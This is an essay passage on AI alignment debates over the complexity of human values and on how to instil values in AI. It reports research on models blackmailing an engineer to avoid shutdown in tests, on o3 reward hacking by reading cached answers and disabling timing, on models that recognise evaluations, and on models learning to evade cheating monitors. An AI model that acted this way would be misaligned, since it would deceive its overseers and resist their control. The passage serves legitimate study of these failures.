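Barnett answered that Soares was asking for more than MIRI had required in its essays. In the essay about the burning building, Yudkowsky described the target as all the judgements a person would make, and an ordinary brain contains those. Yudkowsky has also written that he would settle for much less than perfect values, because he thinks even building a machine that doesn't kill everyone is beyond current techniques. Barnett asked whether Soares believed that no human could single out what is worth optimising, or only that ordinary humans couldn't.

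Soares said that people could not directly specify what they value, or specify it in a form that engineers could attach to a superintelligent search. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the machine at whatever they would conclude after much more thought. The machine would then need the right source for those conclusions. Small flaws in a language model's imitation of how people do philosophy might add up, so following its conclusions could lead to a much worse future than following those of careful people.

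In the same exchange, Soares explained that he had usually pointed out that values are fragile because most audiences need to see that first. He expected an indirect approach to be the right answer to the difficulty of describing goodness. He thought aiming an AI at anything at all was a much larger problem, so fragility was only a small part of his case for worry.

Bensinger gave a similar account of the cauldron. He said the example was meant to show that even a small task is hard to define so that *maximising* it gets the task done without serious side effects, not that the broom was bad at English. In one reader's imagined continuation of the argument, a critic points out that engineers already train systems to do small tasks without wrecking anything, and MIRI predicts that this will stop working once systems produce plans that people cannot supervise.

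Another reader thought the two sides were talking past each other, because they meant different things by "human values":

- Barnett and most of the people commenting meant what people say when someone asks about their values, or about what they would do in various situations. GPT-4 can report this, and so can a stranger in the street.
- MIRI meant what people would want after an idealised process of learning and reflection, which Yudkowsky calls **coherent extrapolated volition**. Working this out would take new concepts and new moral arguments, and the reader thought it about as difficult as making discoveries in science.

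The reader doubted that MIRI's meaning was coherent. But if that meaning is the right one, people do not yet have a full account of their own values to give to a machine.

Barnett answered that a machine with a limited task doesn't need a description of everything of value. Yudkowsky had himself advised building machines for particular tasks before attempting one that acts on its own judgement everywhere. Arbital suggests that describing how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm might be simpler than describing everything of value, though it would probably still be very hard.

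This is a good reply for tasks whose results people can check, and people can now specify many such tasks in ordinary language. But no one has shown that a language model's judgements would remain reliable if a much stronger system searched for whatever the model rates highest.

### Installing the wish

In his reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers a person would give a thumbs-up. He argued that getting something into a machine's predictions is straightforward in theory, but nobody knows how to get it reliably into the machine's preferences. He compared using better predictions to solve that problem to using smoother ball bearings to build a perpetual motion machine. He later added a note to the burning-building essay making the same distinction.

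Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett had explicitly rejected. His own argument was about complexity. If human values need a very long description, a machine's goal has to hit a small target. But the instruction "do whatever GPT-4 says is good" is short, because GPT-4 already contains the long description. This is a reader's summary of his position, and Barnett agreed with it.

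One critic pointed out that "phone a random stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender replied that a stranger would be slower and less intelligent than the machine and would know little about the decision. A language model built into the machine could share all the machine's knowledge and follow its reasoning. That makes the model a much better adviser than the stranger, but the machine's goals must still lead it to follow the advice.

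In 2024, Barnett argued that engineers could connect the function directly to the machine, so the machine would only need to care about the function's output. Yudkowsky answered that the function has to exist physically. If it is a person who presses a button to approve the machine's actions, a machine that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought that supervisors could nearly always stay in control, because checking work tends to be easier than producing it and people can use simpler tools to help them check. By this point they were arguing about whether people could keep a capable machine from corrupting its own source of approval, rather than about the complexity of value.

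Bensinger, whose 2013 essay had already distinguished knowing from caring, shared Yudkowsky's worry that training corrects false beliefs better than wrong goals. He imagined engineers who want a machine to fill the universe with diamonds. If the machine instead wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds will help it do so, it will make diamonds throughout its training and nothing will correct its goal. He added that becoming good at some video games helps a system with others but does not make it care more about diamonds, and that a system with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half.

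Another participant answered that trainers can correct preferences too, because they decide what training penalises. A model that has learned never to lie will lose reward in an example where lying would protect somebody from the Nazis, so it will learn the exception. As the mistakes become subtler, the feedback can become more precise. This seems right for any mistake that shows up in the model's behaviour. It doesn't answer Bensinger's case of the machine that secretly wants digits of pi, because that machine's behaviour in training contains no mistake to penalise.

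Better understanding may not help as much as expected either. Human values take fewer bits to describe in a model that knows more about the world, but so do the alternatives. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit of description makes a goal half as likely. If "what people value" takes 30 bits and "what people will approve of" takes 25, the wrong goal is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the right one. The ratio stays the same if a better model cuts these figures to 15 and 10 bits. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which goal is simpler for a real network. One researcher who made this argument thought the success of language models was some evidence that mere prediction is an especially simple goal.

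Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer and doesn't also share those preferences. This can't be determined directly from how it was trained. Researchers can at least test whether training a model in good values changes what it does in unfamiliar situations.

### Value training that carried over

Anthropic had found that its own and other companies' models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional tests. In one, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour away. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three tests that gave it an incentive to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

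| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

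The first set of examples always showed the right action but did little good. Examples that gave reasons worked much better. The advice was the most surprising success, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step misbehaviour rose to 19%.

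The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training on temptations like those in the three tests was less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which engineers would have missed if they had looked only at the blackmail test.

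Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, without tasks in which Claude used tools. They think that in an unfamiliar dramatic scenario, Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI from other text, including science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

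They therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although it included no examples of how to behave in that test. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn to describe values more completely than it adopts them.

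Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts that discussed the values the models were meant to have, and then on ordinary examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which texts they had been trained on beforehand. Like Yudkowsky's pictures of smiles, the examples fitted more than one lesson, but engineers had some influence over which one a model learned through their choice of texts.

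Good scores on such tests can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' inner workings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had realised when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by experimenting on models whose initial training predated publication of the blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it. They might still have recognised that a scenario was artificial.

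These results make the strongest version of Yudkowsky's pessimism harder to defend. Engineers can change how a model behaves in situations unlike its training, and explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing examples. But they cannot yet tell whether they have given the model the values they intended or something that resembles those values in every test so far.

### Keeping the wish under pressure

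One participant in the debate about GPT-4 thought that language models already care about people's preferences, and that the question was whether a powerful system would do so *robustly*. It would have to avoid caring about rival things such as the accuracy of its predictions, apply its values correctly in new situations, and keep them under much stronger optimisation. The participant would have become more optimistic if developers had made models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

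Kutasov and colleagues tested one kind of pressure by training several versions of a small model further with reinforcement learning. The versions that had studied the constitution kept their advantage and continued to improve. However, this training was meant to make the models less harmful, so it had the same aim as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

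AI models sometimes pursue a reward in ways the user didn't intend. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, set them programming and research tasks and scored the results automatically. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how several models raised their scores by cheating. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. The program also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to take almost no time to run.

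METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Unlike the outcome pump, o3 could tell that its plan was not what the user wanted.

That answer came after the plan, so it doesn't prove that o3 was thinking about the user's intention when it decided to cheat. But reminding it beforehand made almost no difference. METR added instructions such as not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. With every version, o3 still planned to cheat in most of the runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

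Some of this behaviour may have other explanations. On certain tasks, o3 consistently described its cheating as what users wanted. METR also suggests that models may treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, and it admits that the story about scientists was contrived enough for o3 to notice. METR paid people for high scores on the same tasks, which gave them a similar temptation, but it knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did.

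How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. An early version cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, or about 30% of runs, and on one task there o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the second set, which made the program easier to get around and may have suggested the idea. Cheating also varied between models in the scenarios of *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*. o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

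Barnett restated his argument a year after his first post. He wrote that around 2015, many people expected engineers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow literally to a disastrous extreme. He thinks language models do not fit this picture, because they usually do what the user meant. This is true for most everyday requests. In METR's tests, o3 pursued a high score instead of doing what was asked, which is also different from taking the request too literally. This behaviour fits the later finding by Højmark and colleagues that training had made o3 more inclined to side with its grader.

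METR attributes the cheating to training, where cheating often earns reward. Its tests also resemble the tasks on which developers train models to get high scores more than the conversations in which models learn to follow instructions. More training in following instructions, across a wider range of tasks, might therefore stop the cheating, though METR is not confident of this.

A recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares centers on the fear that the tangle of drives left by such training will have catastrophic results in unfamiliar situations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* presents this fear as serious but less worrying than they believe. The cheating that METR saw was far from catastrophic. The programs usually failed in obvious ways, and o3 openly described what it was doing.

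That openness could disappear if developers penalise a model whenever a second model, used as a monitor, catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cites experiments in which models learned to evade it. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repairing the program. Each repair closes only a loophole that somebody has found, but engineers can make repairs before they rely on the model for anything important.
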